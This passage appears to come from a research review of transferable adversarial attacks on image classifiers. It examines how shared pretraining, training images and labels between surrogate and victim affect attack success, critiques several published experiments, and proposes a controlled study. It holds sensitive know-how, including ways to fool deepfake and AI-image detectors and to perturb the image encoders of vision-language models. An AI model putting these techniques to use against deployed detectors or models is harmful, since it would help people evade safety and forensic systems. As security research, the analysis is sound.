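| DenseNet-121 | DeiT, ImageNet | 13.17% | 13.29% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50, birds | 12.71% | 12.84% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50, cars | 4.37% | 12.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | SE-ResNet-101, cars | 6.08% | 15.59% |

The reconstruction loss slightly reduced success on two of the three surrogates themselves. VGG-19's rate, for example, fell from 65.81% to 62.94%. Gonçalves and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss makes the generator less dependent on the surrogate, which would also explain the gains on other networks.

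With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the gains were large on cars but less than one point on every bird and aircraft victim. The same pair of generators presumably produced all these results, since CD-MTA trains only on ImageNet. It is unclear why the reconstruction loss would matter so much more for cars than for aircraft. The tables give one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

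The reconstruction loss may have failed on its own because the encoder was never trained. In normal training, only the feature loss updates the encoder. If Gonçalves and colleagues followed that rule in the ablation, the encoder kept its random starting weights, and the generator would have learned little from matching the altered image to the target with those weights. The result confirms that training needs a surrogate, but it does not show how useful the reconstruction loss would be with an encoder trained in some other way.

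In the same ablation, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator's STL-10 score was weak both when trained without the feature loss (4.50%) and with it (6.69%). If the victim's errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, regardless of which was requested, error rates of about 40% and 60% would produce these scores. The feature loss could therefore have raised the score only by causing more errors, without directing any of them to the requested class.

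### The test for bias towards the training classes

Gonçalves and colleagues used 40,000 altered images for each method to test whether a generator trained on 200 classes had learned to draw little besides those classes. They conclude that CD-MTA does not overfit, because the 200 classes made up only about 20% of the victim classifiers' wrong labels, as with random noise. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer.

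This comparison favours attacks that often succeed. Every requested class was one of the 800 unseen classes, so each success adds a wrong label outside the 200 training classes. An attack with many successes can therefore have a low overall share of wrong labels in the training classes, even if its failures produce training-class labels disproportionately often.

The average success rates with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate give a rough idea of the effect. CD-MTA reached the requested class on 28.5% of images. If 20% of all its wrong labels belonged to the training classes, the share among wrong labels that missed the request was at least

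0.20 / (1 − 0.285) ≈ 28%

The same calculation gives about 30% for CGNC, which almost never reached the requested class, and 35% for GAKer. These are estimates, because the bias test may have covered a different mix of surrogates and victims. They suggest that much of the gap between CD-MTA and CGNC may come from CD-MTA's higher success rate, and that CD-MTA's failures may also have been biased towards the training classes. Counting only the images that missed the requested class would show whether this is true.

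### The need for an example image

CD-MTA needs no class list, but the attacker must have at least one image of the desired class. Gonçalves and colleagues consider this a modest requirement and give the example of face recognition. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone knows who that person is and can find a photograph. The photograph doesn't have to come from the victim model's training data, because a usable recognition system must work on new pictures of the same person.

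The experiments were somewhat easier for the attacker than this example. Target images for the other datasets came from their evaluation sets, so they resembled the victim's training images in framing, resolution and style. An image from elsewhere, such as a drawing of a bunting in a field guide, might work less well. CD-MTA copies the features of one particular image, including its background and layout, and relies on the victim to associate enough of them with the class.

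The victim may also misclassify the example image. In Nakka and Alahi's tests, victims with the same three architectures correctly labelled about 87% of unaltered bird images, 92% of aircraft and 93% to 94% of cars. If the victims here were about as accurate, even a generator that exactly reproduced the victim's response to the target image would fail for roughly one bird target in eight. CD-MTA's success rates were far below the limit set by these misclassifications, so they explain little of the shortfall.

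"Class-agnostic" accurately describes CD-MTA's losses and the input it uses during an attack. It describes the surrogate less well, because the surrogate learned its features from 1,000 labelled classes. The experiments do not include a surrogate trained without labels. A class-agnostic attack may also work better on some classes than on others. Gonçalves and colleagues report averages over all target classes, so a rate of 12% on birds could come from moderate success on most species or high success on a few distinctive ones.

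*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also uses a single image to specify the desired answer, but assumes the attacker knows much more about the victim. The victim's owner has built a classifier on a public encoder, which the attacker can download. The attacker trains a generator to make the encoder's features for an altered image resemble its features for a chosen "threat image", while a second loss limits the visible change. The attacker doesn't know which classes the owner added on top of the encoder. But because the surrogate encoder is part of the victim, this attack avoids the hardest part of CD-MTA's task, which is transferring the perturbation to separately trained features.

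## Shared pretraining between surrogate and victim

A surrogate and a victim can share most of their training even if their classes and final training sets differ. For example, many owners of a bird classifier download a network pretrained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that has a logit for each species, and train the result on bird photographs. The attacker can download the same network and build the surrogate from it.

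| Relation | What the two networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen common backbone | every weight before the last layer | both owners keep the downloaded weights and train only a new last layer |
| Fine-tuned common backbone | the starting weights | both start from one download and then adjust all its weights |
| Separate backbones, same public dataset | pretraining images and labels | a VGG-16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim, both pretrained on ImageNet |
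| No common training | nothing known | an ImageNet surrogate and a bird classifier trained from random weights |

In every row, the bird photographs can be new to the attacker, and the surrogate's class list can lack the species. A paper that considers only the last stage of training can therefore describe any of these victims as trained on unseen data.

### A frozen common backbone

Let φ(x) be the feature vector that the backbone computes from image x. The victim's logit for class c is v_c · φ(x) plus a constant, where v_c is the last layer's weight vector for that class. If the surrogate and victim share a frozen backbone, the attacker can compute φ for any image and lacks only the victim's last layer. A perturbation then changes the features identically in both networks, and whether it transfers depends on whether the victim's last layer relies on those features.

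An attacker who wants a specific class can get around even that. Suppose z is a photograph of an indigo bunting, and the attacker finds a perturbation δ that brings φ(x + δ) close to φ(z). On the altered image, the lead of class t over class j is at least

(lead of t over j on z) − ‖v_t − v_j‖ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖

If the altered image's features exactly match those of z, the victim gives both images the same label, whatever the victim's last layer contains. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* exploits this, using its "threat image" as z. Fine-tuning removes the guarantee because the victim's φ then differs from the attacker's.

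Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, studied attackers who know the victim's backbone but not its last layer, or "head". They first tested whether an attack needs the surrogate's head. The surrogate and the victim were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Instead of logits, the attack used the distances between the image's features and the average features of each class. It changed the image to move its features away from the correct class's average and towards the others.

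At a budget of 8/255, this attack lowered the victim's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for an ordinary attack on the logits. At 4/255, the logit attack was slightly better, lowering accuracy to 35.24% compared with 37.64%. The surrogate's head therefore added little, although the attacker still needed labelled CIFAR-10 images to compute the averages.

Their second attack is "label-blind". The attacker has no labelled data from the victim's task and does not know how many classes the victim has. For each image, the attack has three steps:

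1. Feed the unaltered image to the complete ImageNet network, including its original last layer, and rank the 1,000 logits.
2. Choose an ImageNet class by its rank, for example the second highest.
3. Run an ordinary iterative attack towards that class, starting from a small random perturbation.

The objective is defined on the labels of the downloaded network. The image does not need to show an ImageNet class, because the chosen class only supplies a direction in which to push the features.

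The victim was an ImageNet ResNet-50 with frozen convolutional layers and a new last layer trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. An 80-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered its accuracy from 77.90% to 33.81%. The abstract reports a drop of "over 40%", meaning percentage points. The drop is 44 points, or 57% of the original accuracy. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude lowered accuracy to 55.62%, so noise alone could produce about half the drop.

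The paper contradicts itself by describing the victim as a ResNet-50 and then saying that the attack used "the same" ResNet-18. If the two networks did differ, the experiment tested separate backbones trained on one dataset, which would make the result more impressive.

Abdelkader and colleagues also found that the attack caused more errors when it targeted classes to which the ImageNet network already assigned high probability. They infer that the features easiest to disturb in the surrogate are also easiest to disturb in a victim trained on a different dataset. This is unsurprising when the two share a frozen backbone, since the features are identical. The label-blind test included no victim with unrelated weights, so it cannot show how much of the attack's success depends on the shared backbone. ImageNet also contains many classes similar to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

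### Deepfake detectors with known training histories

Estimating the effect of shared pretraining requires many networks with known histories. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers that decide whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated. The 60 cover every combination of three properties:

- six architectures, of which three are convolutional networks and three are transformers
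- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition
- five sets of manipulated faces: swapped faces, re-enacted faces, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four together

They fine-tuned all the weights of each of the 60 pretrained detectors. They then used each detector as the surrogate to perturb 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered surrogate-victim pairs for each of two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise.

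An attack succeeded if a manipulated image that the victim had detected now passed as authentic. The average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

Mamede and colleagues estimated each property's association with transfer by holding the others fixed. For pretraining, they compared pairs that had the same surrogate architecture, victim architecture and sets of manipulated faces, and differed only in whether the pretraining matched. The table gives the average difference in success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

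| Property shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Set of manipulated faces | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Shared pretraining was associated with higher transfer under both attacks, but its importance relative to architecture depended on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between networks, although they did not measure gradients or features. They also think the result suggests that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining.

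The pretraining comparison averages over 870 matched comparisons. In 750 of them, the surrogate and the victim had different architectures, so they could share pretraining data but not initial weights. Even if the difference in transfer had been 100 points, the largest possible, in each of the other 120, the 750 would have to average at least 8.6 points to produce the figure reported for CW-EOT. With that attack, pretraining on the same dataset was therefore associated with more transfer even between different architectures. For AutoAttack, the same calculation does not rule out an average difference of zero across the 750.

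Among existing detectors, an association between shared pretraining and transfer could have other causes. Detectors with the same pretraining might also come from one laboratory and share code, image processing or training photographs, any of which could raise transfer. Mamede and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training every combination themselves.

Some confounding remains, because the two kinds of pretraining came with different training settings and, for most architectures, different pixel scaling. Each combination also had only one training run. All 60 detectors learned from the same authentic faces and have the same two classes, so the experiment does not directly test transfer between models with disjoint label sets.

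In a further test, an attack on an image counted as successful if a perturbation from any surrogate in a pool fooled the victim. The pool excluded surrogates that shared the victim's architecture or its complete set of manipulated faces, and average success was still 64.48%. But the pool included surrogates with the same pretraining as the victim, so this figure does not measure the success of an attacker who has no data in common with the victim. An attacker would also need feedback from the victim to know which perturbation had worked.

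### How the bird, car and aircraft victims began

Many published results on fine-grained victims come from networks trained with Destruction and Construction Learning (DCL). In *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2019) cut each training photograph into a grid of patches and shuffle neighbouring patches. The network has to classify both the intact and the shuffled version, which makes it rely on local details such as markings. They tested the method on CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft with ResNet-50 and VGG-16 backbones, both of which started from ImageNet weights.

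In *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) attacked DCL classifiers of all three kinds with an ImageNet VGG-16 as the surrogate. They call the three datasets "unknown target domains". Their nine victims average 90.81% accuracy on unaltered images, the same as Nakka and Alahi's nine, so both papers probably used the same published weights.

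If those weights came from the standard DCL procedure, the ResNet-50 victims were pretrained on ImageNet. The evidence for the other two architectures, SENet154 and SE-ResNet-101, is less direct. The instructions for Chen and colleagues' code refer users who want more backbones to the "pretrainedmodels" library, with SENet154 as an example. They also list commands for training "from scratch", but the alternative is to resume from a saved checkpoint, so the phrase may not mean starting from random weights.

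A ResNet-50 bird classifier with this history is only partly new to an ImageNet attacker. Its bird photographs are unseen, but it was first trained on the same ImageNet photographs and 1,000 labels as the surrogate. On the ladder of data access, its first stage of training belongs on the top step and only its last stage on the bottom one. The same qualification applies to Gonçalves and colleagues' tests of CD-MTA on victims with DCL weights.

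In some of those tests the surrogate was also a ResNet-50, so it and the victim may have started from the same weights. If they did, the shared weights gave no decisive advantage, since DenseNet-121 was the better surrogate even against the ResNet-50 bird classifier.

Yang and colleagues also brought more data into the attack by training their generator with CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with text. They used CLIP to move the altered image's features towards the name of an unrelated ImageNet class and away from the name of the correct one. This made the attack stronger than BIA, whose feature loss it includes. CLIP's training data may well include photographs of the birds, cars and aircraft that the victims classify.

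However, transfer does not require shared pretraining. For most images, Li and colleagues' CDTA fooled bird classifiers that had been trained from random weights. This result cannot be compared with those for DCL victims to measure the effect of pretraining, because the budgets, architectures and measures of success all differ.

A direct test would train one architecture twice on the same bird images, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights, and attack both versions with the same perturbations. Each version would also need its own noise baseline, since the one trained from random weights would probably be less accurate. Less is known about targeted attacks, because CDTA is untargeted and CD-MTA succeeded on birds, cars and aircraft against victims that probably started from ImageNet weights.

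### Public image-text encoders

CLIP and its successors encode images and text separately as vectors. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. Users can therefore choose the classes at the time of use, and an attacker's encoder can represent any class that a victim's encoder can.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations on public encoders of this type. The attack searches for one pattern, within a budget of 12/255, that makes the encoders' outputs for altered images as different as possible from their outputs for the originals. It draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders but uses only a quarter of them at each step, choosing those with the highest values of

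R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is high if the pattern has not yet fooled encoder i. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely selected. Here n_i is the number of times it has selected encoder i, and n is the total number of selections.

The victims were nine encoders outside the pool, tested on eight classification datasets. Huang and colleagues measure untargeted success as the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a sentence, which is added to the dataset's class phrases. The attack succeeds if the victim ranks that sentence above every real class. The last column is derived from the training data listed in the paper.

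| Encoders in the pool | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Victims that share a named training collection with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 2 of 9 |
| 32 | 73.6% | 79.7% | 3 of 9 |
| 64 | 75.6% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 |

The targeted rates are far above CD-MTA's on victims trained on other datasets, but the task is easier in one respect because the surrogates can encode the attacker's sentence directly, so the attacker needs no proxy class or example image. With the largest pool, success was 100% on CIFAR-10 but 57.2% on ImageNet, where the sentence competes with 1,000 classes.

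The larger pools also shared more training data with the victims, so the rise in success from 16 to 64 encoders cannot be attributed only to the number of encoders. The other five victims are OpenAI's original CLIP encoders. OpenAI trained them on WebImageText, a dataset it has not released, and no surrogate in any pool is listed as trained on it.

Even so, the surrogates may have been trained on many of the same pictures. Huang and colleagues write that most of their surrogates were trained on web collections drawn from sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They add that the collections LAION and DataComp lack detailed descriptions of their images. Collections with different names can contain the same photographs, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare WebImageText with the other collections.

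In two of the other tests, the victim's image encoder was trained only on this undisclosed collection. The victims, OpenFlamingo-3B and LLaVA-7B, are language models that receive images through one of OpenAI's encoders. The pattern from the largest pool lowered their scores for captioning everyday photographs by 53.3% and 29.6%, respectively. The attack thus transfers to an encoder that shares no listed training data with the surrogates, although the damage depends heavily on the rest of the model.

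Meta-UAP, an older attack, computes a universal pattern on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have less training in common with the victims. It lowered the nine encoders' accuracy by 50.8%. C-PGC, computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 encoder, lowered it by 51.6%, even though that encoder and the OpenAI victims were all trained on WebImageText. The comparison is rough, because Meta-UAP used three surrogates and C-PGC used one, and Huang and colleagues report no figures for random noise.

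The images on which the attacker computes the pattern matter much less than the encoders. With the pool of 16, replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs, lowered untargeted success only from 69.2% to 65.4%. When Huang and colleagues used encoders fine-tuned on aerial and satellite pictures, the pattern resembled such pictures even when they computed it on ImageNet photographs.

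## How much knowledge of data and labels adds to attack success

An attacker who has the victim's training images and class list should do better than one who has neither, but few researchers have measured how much better. Jalwana and colleagues reviewed the tests of 18 attacks published between 2013 and 2021. In all 18 cases, the surrogate and the victim shared some classes, and in all but two they also shared some training images. The exceptions were the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues and the query-based attack of Papernot and colleagues. The review omits some attacks, such as CD-AP, which Naseer and colleagues had tested in 2019 with a chest X-ray surrogate and ImageNet victims.

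### Surrogates trained on scraped photographs

To attack ImageNet classifiers without ImageNet's photographs, Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google, matching ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Their experiments used only 25 classes that often appear outdoors. They removed irrelevant images by hand (about a quarter of the total) and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images per class.

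The surrogates had 2, 14 or 25 classes. The two-class surrogates separated one kind of image, such as koalas, from everything else. Jalwana and colleagues then trained versions of Poursaeed and colleagues' generator that turn random noise into an image-independent perturbation. The victims were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, all pretrained on ImageNet.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victims lost on average. Each row is a group of surrogates that the generator was trained to fool together. The last column gives results for surrogates trained on ImageNet itself.

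| Surrogates | Scraped, 2 classes | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

(The text of the paper describes the largest scraped-data surrogates as having 25 classes, but the table with these results gives 24.)

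The ImageNet surrogates did better than the scraped-data surrogates by 3.9, 10.4 and 13.8 points. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of the victim's data and classes leads researchers to overestimate transfer. Even without the victim's photographs, however, the scraped-data surrogates achieved 81% to 93% of the effect of the ImageNet surrogates.

The ImageNet surrogates had the victim's photographs, but they also had more classes and more images. They learned 1,000 classes from about 1.2 million images, while the largest scraped-data surrogates learned 25 classes from about 25,000. If more classes and more images help the attacker, the source of the photographs accounts for only part of the gap. Jalwana and colleagues had about 2,000 scraped images per ImageNet label before cleaning, so they could have come much closer to a fair comparison by training surrogates with all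 1,000 classes.

The number of classes also had an uneven effect. Going from 14 to 25 classes added 13.6 points in the first row and 2.4 in the second, but subtracted 2.9 in the third. Adding a ResNet-34 to the first group of 14-class surrogates increased the drop from 40.33 to 61.02 points, a larger change than any gap between scraped data and ImageNet. The table gives one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

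Most of the labels overlap as well. All the tests used six classes that the victims and the surrogates with 14 or 25 classes recognise: trailer truck, tank, police van, military uniform, gorilla and koala. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who knows some of the victim's classes and collects new photographs of them, rather than one whose classes are all different from the victim's. Of the eleven classes added to go from 14 to 25, ten are not ImageNet labels, so the victims lack them. Adding the eleven classes improved the attack for two of the three groups, which suggests that classes the victim lacks can still make a surrogate more useful. The roughly 11,000 extra training images could also explain the improvement.

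Jalwana and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget for these tests. They also do not report results for random noise, which could account for part of each drop.

Jalwana and colleagues support their interpretation with a lemma: if two networks f₁ and f₂ have different weights but both correctly classify the same distribution of images, then ρ(f₁) ≈ ρ(f₂), where ρ is the "abstract representation" that a network has learned. They add a corollary that networks that share only some of their classes represent those shared classes differently. But they don't define ρ precisely or say how close two representations must be, and they give an intuitive argument instead of a proof. The lemma is also hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' finding that changes to hidden activations rarely transferred, even between networks trained on the same images and classes. The lemma might still hold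 if ρ ignored how a network arranges its activations, but Jalwana and colleagues don't say whether it does.

### The claim that binary classifiers are more robust

Jalwana and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using ImageNet surrogates to attack the networks trained on scraped photographs. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.05 points for victims with 2 classes, 37.97 for those with 14 and 49.91 for those with 25. They conclude that binary classifiers are "inherently more robust" and suggest using them where robustness is vital.

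These averages combine different groups of surrogates. The figure for binary victims includes attacks with one, two and three surrogates, while the other two figures come only from attacks with three or four. Jalwana and colleagues tested only one group, MobileNet-V3 with DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, against all three kinds of victim. The drops were 33.79 points for victims with 2 classes, 43.87 for those with 14 and 27.31 for those with the most classes, which were therefore the most robust. The averages for the non-binary victims also don't match the individual results, which average 39.59 and 48.30.

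Accuracy drops are a poor way to compare classifiers with different numbers of classes. If half the test images show koalas, a koala detector that gives the same answer for every image is still right 50% of the time. The binary classifiers averaged about 92% on unaltered validation images, so they would lose 42 points if they gave the same answer every time. The 25-class networks averaged about 82% and would fall to 4%, a loss of 78 points. The reported drops are about 73% of the possible loss for the binary classifiers and 64% for the 25-class ones. If the binary tests were balanced, the binary classifiers would be slightly less robust by this measure.

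### Varying shared images and shared classes

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) removed two of these confounds by keeping the number of classes and the size of the training set constant. They gave each network half of a dataset's classes and half as many training images as usual. On CIFAR-100, for example, the surrogate and the victim each had 50 classes and shared between 2 and 50 of them. Within the shared classes, the two networks had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images in common.

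Richards and colleagues trained a new surrogate and victim with the same architecture for every combination, and repeated this five times with different random choices of classes and images. They attacked the surrogate's class scores with up to 1,000 steps and measured how much the victim's accuracy fell on test images from the shared classes. The perturbation limit was 0.3, nearly five times the common 16/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

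The table shows how the fall in accuracy correlated with each kind of overlap. A positive value means the attack tended to do more damage as the overlap increased. Mini-ImageNet contains reduced-size images from 100 ImageNet classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
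| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attacks were usually stronger when there was more overlap, but each kind of overlap had the opposite effect on one dataset. Some intermediate combinations also produced stronger attacks than the extremes. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack lowered accuracy by 35 points when the networks shared half their classes and 75% of the images in those classes, a larger drop than in any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues do not explain these patterns.

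The correlations show how regular the trends are, not how large, so a correlation of 0.82 does not mean that sharing images helps much. The design also links the two kinds of overlap. If two networks share 2 of their 50 classes and all the images in them, only about 4% of their training images are the same, compared with 100% if they share all 50 classes. The same percentage of shared images therefore represents a different amount of shared training data depending on how many classes the networks share.

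The test images change too, because they come only from the shared classes. With only two shared classes, the result depends heavily on which two were drawn at random. This may explain why results varied more between runs when the networks shared fewer classes, which Richards and colleagues treat as an added risk for the attacker. Testing only on shared classes also makes it impossible to test networks that have no classes in common.

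Suya and colleagues cite this work as evidence that removing the overlap can significantly weaken an attack. That fairly describes the trend for shared images on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but the trend on CIFAR-10 was the opposite.

Richards and colleagues also designed an attack that does not require knowing the victim's classes. At each of 250 steps, it computes 100 changes to the image, each with the surrogate's class scores masked at random, and averages them. The masking stops the attack from relying on one easy confusion, such as that between two breeds of dog. With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, while success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. This suggests that part of the effect of class overlap came from an attack that overfitted to the surrogate's classes.

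Adversarial training teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. In one test on Mini-ImageNet, victims trained this way did worse under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 points, when they shared few classes with the surrogates. But the surrogates were also adversarially trained, so the victims may have become weaker or the surrogates' perturbations may have become more transferable.

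### No shared images but mostly shared labels

Richards and colleagues report results for untargeted attacks. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues measured the success of both untargeted and targeted attacks in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. They built two datasets, A and B, from different ImageNet classes, with no images in common. Each has 15 broad classes, and ten of the class labels appear in both. For example, the "bird" class in A consists of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while in B it consists of house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels.

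The attacks used ResNet-50 surrogates against DenseNet-121 victims, with 10 steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives averages over the victims trained on A and on B, calculated from the individual results. FDA is the five-layer version of the Feature Distribution Attack without cross-entropy, and TMIM uses class scores.

| Surrogate's training data | Error rate, FDA | Targeted success, FDA | Error rate, TMIM | Targeted success, TMIM |
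|---|---|---|---|---|
| the victim's own dataset | 79.6% | 75.7% | 31.7% | 20.3% |
| the other 15-class dataset | 75.0% | 58.0% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| all of ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 58.8% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 3.0% |

Moving to the other dataset lowered FDA's targeted success by 18 points but its error rate by less than 5. TMIM lost over 40% of its targeted success but caused more errors than before. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that transfer between distributions is worse than transfer within one. This is true of all the targeted results but not of TMIM's error rates. Sharing data and labels evidently matters more for making the victim predict a chosen class than for causing a mistake.

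The last row is more surprising because a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, including every one of the victim's training images, was less useful than one trained on none of them. The ImageNet surrogate divides the images differently, with separate classes for jays and magpies where the victim has only "bird". Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that its class boundaries are no longer relevant to the victim, because adding cross-entropy on the class scores lowered FDA's targeted success in this case. A surrogate with classes similar to the victim's can therefore be more useful than one trained on the victim's images. The comparison does not prove that labels are the cause, since the ImageNet surrogate also had far more classes and training data.

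In the opposite direction, they attacked an ImageNet victim with surrogates trained on A and B. FDA caused errors on about 60% of images, almost the same rate as from ImageNet to the small datasets. This does not fit the prediction, based on Tramèr and colleagues' thought experiment, that perturbations transfer better from a broad surrogate to a narrow victim. Targeted success was only 12%, but the victim had 1,000 classes instead of 15. With a surrogate trained on a larger 20-class dataset, FDA's error rate rose to 80.5% and its targeted success to 22.4%. The wider range of images and the higher number of classes could both have contributed.

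These tests cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the labels either, because moving from A to B replaces all the images and a third of the labels together. In later tests on disjoint ImageNet groups, FDA's targeted success averaged 32.5% in the easier test. We cannot subtract those later results to find the value of the ten shared labels, because the later tests used other classes and attacked two surrogates jointly.

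### The quality and quantity of the attacker's own data

Suya and colleagues found that, in the literature they surveyed, attacks with partial overlap in data or labels achieved better results than attacks with none. They describe this as expected, but the papers they compared attacked different victim models and used different methods, so the comparison does not measure how much the overlap adds.

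The effect of data quantity is even less clear. Suya and colleagues write that attacks which need data to train a good surrogate weaken when data are scarce, but that the experiments do not show how scarce data must be before success falls nearly to chance. They ask researchers to test each attack with both scarce and plentiful data. The effect may differ for surrogates and generators. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests with a chest X-ray surrogate, reducing the generator's training set from 80,000 paintings to 10,000 did not weaken the feature-distance attack.

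Good surrogates can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Suya and colleagues tested a random search called the Square Attack, which uses all of the victim's class scores. On its own, it fooled the victim on every image, after 2,317 queries on average. When they first computed perturbations on four surrogates and used the search only where these failed, the average fell to 117. All four surrogates had training data much like the victim's, so the experiment does not show how quickly this benefit shrinks as the data diverge.

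Queries can make up for some missing data. Jalwana and colleagues blended images from different classes until the victim's label changed, then trained binary surrogates on images near that boundary, using the victim's labels. Mixing pairs of photographs improved on the plain transfer attack by about 3.5%, with 100,000 images per class. The improvement rose to 5.1%, with a tenth as many images, when they made the blends with an adversarial attack on a robust network.

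Details of the attack can affect success more than any of the differences in data described above. Suya and colleagues ran a targeted iterative attack with random resizing on an ImageNet DenseNet-201. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it longer, using the same surrogates trained on the same data. The 10-step results for A and B may therefore misstate how much the attacker's knowledge adds to attack success.

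### Detectors with the same labels but different training sources

Another way to isolate the effect of data is to keep the labels fixed. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), every classifier has the same two classes, "real" and "generated". The classifiers detect pictures made by diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. Each classifier passes a picture through all or part of a diffusion model and measures how much the result differs from the original, because the difference is usually smaller for generated pictures.

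Jiang and colleagues combined three detection methods with four image generators to make 12 detectors. They perturbed images against a surrogate detector, with a budget of 8/255, and tested whether the perturbations transferred to victim detectors that used another method and, in most cases, were trained on another generator's images. The victims' average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% for all six pairings of surrogate and victim methods. Random noise of the same strength did less damage in some cases. On FLUX images with random noise, for example, one method kept an accuracy of about 85% and another about 75%.

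When a victim's accuracy fell to 50%, Jiang and colleagues found that it was usually giving every image the same label rather than guessing. The test set was half real and half generated, so this made exactly half the answers correct. To find out which label each detector would give, they fed the detectors pure noise. One detector labelled all of it "generated", while those using another method labelled all of it "real". If perturbed images have the same effect as pure noise, an attacker who wants a generated picture to pass as real will always succeed against some detectors and always fail against others. The attacker cannot tell which will happen from a fall to 50% accuracy.

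The training sources were also more alike than they appear from the results. Every detector's real images came from ImageNet, and the generated ones used prompts based on ImageNet's class names. Each average covered 16 pairings of generators, four of which paired a generator with itself. Most importantly, nearly all the attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%, so differences in training data could have little visible effect. Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiment, which also had two fixed labels, avoided this problem and found that attacks transferred better when the sets of manipulated faces matched.

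### A controlled experiment

An experiment to separate these effects could start with 200 ImageNet classes and 1,200 images of each, divided into two halves of 600. The victim learns from one half, with the 200 narrow classes combined into 20 broad ones of ten each, such as birds or road vehicles. The victim stays the same throughout, and each surrogate learns from 120,000 images of the same 200 narrow classes. Only three properties of the surrogate change:

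| Property | Values | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Shared images | 100%, 50%, 0% | take images from the victim's half, from both halves or from the other half |
| Shared labels | 20, 10 or 0 of the victim's 20 classes | keep that many broad classes intact and regroup the remaining narrow ones |
| Number of classes | 20 or 60 | combine the regrouped narrow classes into larger or smaller groups |

Regrouping can change the labels without changing the images. A new class might combine one kind of bird with one kind of lorry and one kind of chair, so the surrogate trains on all the victim's bird images but never learns the class "bird". If all 20 broad classes stay intact, no narrow classes are left to regroup, so the surrogate can only have 20 classes. This leaves five combinations of labels and class counts. With three levels of image overlap, that makes 15 kinds of surrogate.

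Five training runs of each would require 75 surrogates per architecture. All of them, and several copies of the victim, should start from random weights, because a common pretrained network would give every surrogate some of the victim's training. The effect of shared images is then

average of (success with 100% shared − success with 0% shared)

over pairs of surrogates with the same labels and number of classes. The effects of labels and class count follow in the same way, and the five runs show how much of each difference could be chance.

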